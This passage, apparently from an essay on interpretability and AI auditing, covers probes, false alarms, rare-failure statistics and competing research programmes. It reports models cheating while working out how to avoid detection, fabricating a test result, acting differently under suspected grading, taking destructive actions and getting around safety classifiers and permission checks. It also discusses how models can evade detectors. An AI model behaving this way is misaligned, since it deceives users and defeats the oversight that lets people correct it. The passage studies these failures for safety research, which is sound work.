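Detectors built on the autoencoder's more readable description were less accurate than probes, although the comparison covers only a few tasks. A likely reason is that an autoencoder loses part of the activity before it reaches the detector, as even the largest one for GPT-4 did. A probe uses the original activity and is trained with labels to pick out the relevant part.

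A probe can still learn to detect the wrong thing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* relays a warning that probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes a test may respond to the format of the prompt. If all the test prompts in the training examples begin with a long list of instructions and none of the other prompts do, a probe that only detects such lists will get a perfect score on those examples.

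False alarms also limit detectors, even accurate ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about nine flags in ten are mistakes. This may be acceptable if a slower, more careful system reviews each flag. If only one request in a million were harmful, the probe would raise more than 10,000 false alarms for each harmful request it caught.

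### Finding what nobody was looking for

A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect. A broad, rough description of the network's activity can be more useful than a precise probe for finding unexpected properties, because a person can check whatever looks odd.

Barez and colleagues describe a game in which researchers practised this. One group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams, who didn't know the goal, used different techniques to look for it. A weakness of the game was that some teams had access to training data in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious, so a good search engine might have helped them find the goal. A model with a real hidden goal may have no such documents in its training data.

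In 2026, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in audits of its most capable models. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the readouts indicated that it was internally working out how to avoid detection. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity at the time represented those actions as violations.

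Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes how an AI investigator compared transcripts with the readouts to find mismatches. A Claude model grouped the findings into patterns, which people then reviewed. In one pattern, the model left out a caveat that was represented as important in its activity. In another, it deliberated at length about a harmful action, while the readouts suggested that it had already decided to go ahead.

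In one case, a user asked an early version of the model to improve the computer opponent in a browser game. The model wrote two strategies and reported that in its own runs the second "wins decisively", but it could not run code in that conversation. The readouts at those words described a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

A careful person could have caught this false claim without the readouts, since the transcript shows that no run took place. The readouts add evidence that the model invented the result rather than losing track of what it had done. If so, better record-keeping wouldn't fix the problem, though it might prevent a mix-up.

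In another case, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well throughout, encouraging the user to turn to friends and a therapist. No one had mentioned an evaluation, but the readouts repeatedly described the conversation as something a grader would score. Behavioural tests alone would have recorded only the good behaviour.

Anthropic found no sign of serious misalignment in any of these patterns. However, the audit mostly covered transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so it was a narrower search for unexpected problems than it might seem. A readout also summarizes thousands of numbers in a few phrases, so it omits a lot and may be wrong. This is tolerable for discovery, because a false lead wastes an hour of someone's time, while a true one may reveal a problem that nobody had thought to test for.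 But if an audit finds no problems, that is weak evidence that none exist.

### The argument from rare cases

Compression is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that people can shorten an account of a model only by dropping exceptions, and that the risk often lies in those exceptions. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule gets right. They also cite Bob Rehder of New York University, who wrote that looking for explanations leads learners towards general patterns, so that "explanation may be detrimental in domains where exceptions are common".

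Suppose a model answers a billion requests and fails dangerously on one in a million, or 1,000 in total. An explanation that is right about 99% of the requests is wrong about 10 million, which could include all 1,000 failures. An explanation that is right about 99.99% is still wrong about 100,000, which could also include every failure. An explanation has to be right about more than 99.9999% of the requests to guarantee that it is right about at least one failure.

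If the errors fell at random, an explanation that was 99% right would still cover about 990 of the 1,000 failures. But the shortest explanations omit rare things first. Suppose a clause that describes when the failure happens takes 200 bits to write. Without the clause, each failure needs a correction of about 20 bits, enough to pick out a one-in-a-million event. A sample of 100,000 requests contains 0.1 failures on average, so the clause adds 200 bits and removes about 2 bits of corrections. An explanation chosen for its short description length will leave it out. In a sample of a billion requests, the clause would remove about 20,000 bits of corrections, so the explanation would include it.

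Researchers could give dangerous failures extra weight, so that even a single one would justify a long clause in the explanation. But this works only for failures they have already seen or imagined, and unforeseen failures are more worrying.

Barez and colleagues also warn that if researchers have examined 30% of a model's computations and found no mechanism for deception, there may still be one in the other 70%. They recommend that reports state the limits of the search, as in "no deception circuit was found" among the 10% of connections with the highest scores. Such a statement is honest, but it doesn't give a regulator the assurance they want about the whole model.

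Testing a model from outside has the same weakness. The standard behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 investigations, each usually containing many conversations. With ten conversations in each, the audit would have about a 4% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. For a 95% chance, the auditors would need about 3 million conversations. Anthropic also considers a model that deliberately takes a harmful action so rarely that it would probably never do so in testing, but would do so a few times in widespread use.

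*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment depends on the model's goals as well as its behavior in tests. This is a good argument for examining the model's internals, but it doesn't show that an explanation a person can read would be enough to establish alignment.

### Knowing where to look

The main reply to the argument from rare cases is that a lossy explanation can guide a search for failures even if it can't replace one. Suppose an explanation suggests that a one-in-a-million failure can happen only when a particular feature is active, and that the feature is active in one request in 10,000. If this is correct, the failure rate within those requests is one in 100. Testers who concentrate on them need about 300 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, instead of 3 million. The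 explanation doesn't have to predict when the failure will happen or describe the rest of the model.

The saving depends on the explanation being right about that one feature. If the failure can also happen by another route, 300 clean results are no evidence about that route, and the testers may be more confident than they would be without the explanation. This worry is plausible because some networks have backup components.

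Researchers can also use an incomplete explanation to detect when it stops applying. They can run it alongside the model and measure how much of the activity it fails to account for on each request. A system could then pause or ask for human review whenever the unexplained share is unusually large, without anyone having to know in advance what the dangerous request will be. Barez and colleagues describe similar monitors, which learn what a model's activity normally looks like and flag anything far from it.

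This helps only if dangerous requests look unusual inside the model. They may not, and many harmless requests will. The malware request with scrambled spelling, which attribution graphs mostly failed to explain, would probably have set off an alarm of this kind, but so, probably, would a harmless message full of typos.

Ordinary monitoring can sometimes catch rare behaviour too. While its own staff were using Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting other agents with their permission checks disabled. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Catching them required no explanation of the model's internals, but it was only possible after the actions had happened, which is too late for a failure that does irreparable harm the first time.

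### Three research programmes

Interpretability researchers disagree about what to do in this situation, and three positions have attracted the most attention.

Neel Nanda, who led the study of the modular-addition network, and colleagues at Google DeepMind no longer aim for complete reverse engineering. They now take an approach that Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability. They start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and look for a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress on that problem. One example is finding a hidden goal that another team has planted in a model. They then try the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the model's internals. The task determines how much detail they need, much as observed patterns do in pattern-oriented modelling.

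Their experience with sparse autoencoders pushed them in this direction. They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but couldn't say what a lower error was good for. They learned more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, and concluded that autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody has specified, but that researchers who know what they are looking for should build a dataset and study it directly.

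A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only to a model's explicit plans to lie would do very well on a test full of such plans but fail on a model that deceives people more subtly. Nanda's team acknowledges this and advises researchers to keep checking that a task still measures progress toward the real goal.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends full understanding as a goal. Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models at OpenAI, compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and together they may suggest a misleading picture. A debugger shows programmers at once how many of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it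 will stop working than people who are just "whacking your model on the head".

Gao doesn't claim that full understanding is close, or even certain to be possible. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of faithfulness, so the field has to use weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve. Gao sees this as a strength because it leaves plenty of room for measurable progress. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't explain the perceptron layers at all. The sparse models have circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao admits that the comparison is not quite fair, because the newer circuits come from models trained to be readable.

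A commenter on Gao's essay asked what full understanding could mean. The commenter argued that if one person must be able to answer any question about the model, the goal is out of reach, because a model contains more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Having plenty of time for each question doesn't help, because a perfect answer must still rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would overturn it. If well-supported but imperfect answers are enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious. This objection seems right about perfect answers, but it is compatible with Gao's practical claim that pursuing strict faithfulness will produce better imperfect answers than pursuing usefulness directly.

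Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with a network's large-scale organisation, much as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule and psychologists usually explain behaviour without tracking individual neurons. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that represent something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that overall organisation matters more than any single component. They think mechanistic interpretability has achieved very little in more than a decade of work.

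### Where they part

The pragmatic and top-down positions are close in practice. Subtracting a direction for "fictional scenario" from Sonnet 4.5 fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's description of representation engineering and is also a standard example of pragmatic interpretability. The two camps differ more over what detailed work is still useful for. Nanda's team would still use a circuit, however complicated, if it beat simpler methods on a task that matters.

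The argument from rare cases, though, counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's own remedy at least as much as against circuits. A single direction for honesty is a far more compressed description of a model than a 150-part circuit, and it covers exceptions no better. They can answer that engineers don't rely on the direction as an explanation, because they test whether the altered model meets a safety objective. The assurance then comes from the tests, which also miss one-in-a-million failures.

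Nanda's team and Gao disagree more deeply, partly about what networks are like. Nanda's team believes a network has some clear structure that drives most of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help its performance. They are content to work with the clear part and look for ways to limit the damage the rest can do. Gao is betting that better methods will make much of the tail readable too. The results so far don't settle the disagreement. Circuits have shrunk a great deal in sparse models, but most of the nonzero weights in these models still have no reliable short rule.

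They also disagree about timing. Nanda's team thinks the first truly dangerous systems may arrive fairly soon and will probably resemble current language models, so methods that work on today's models have a good chance of working on those systems too. If Gao is right that those systems will be very different, many of today's probes and steering directions will be useless by then, and general knowledge of how networks compute would help more. The measurements of faithfulness made so far don't settle this disagreement.

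Another reader of Gao's essay raised a problem that gets worse as people rely more on partial methods. If developers use a detector to choose between models or to train them, they favour models that don't set it off, including any that have the bad property in a form the detector misses. The reader expects full understanding to be less prone to this problem, because developers could correct the cause of the bad property instead of training away the signal. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend the ambitious approach to anyone whose main aim is to guarantee, in the long term, that a model has no harmful behaviour. They judge the approach slow to produce results and hard to scale. No one has yet given such a guarantee for a frontier model by any method.
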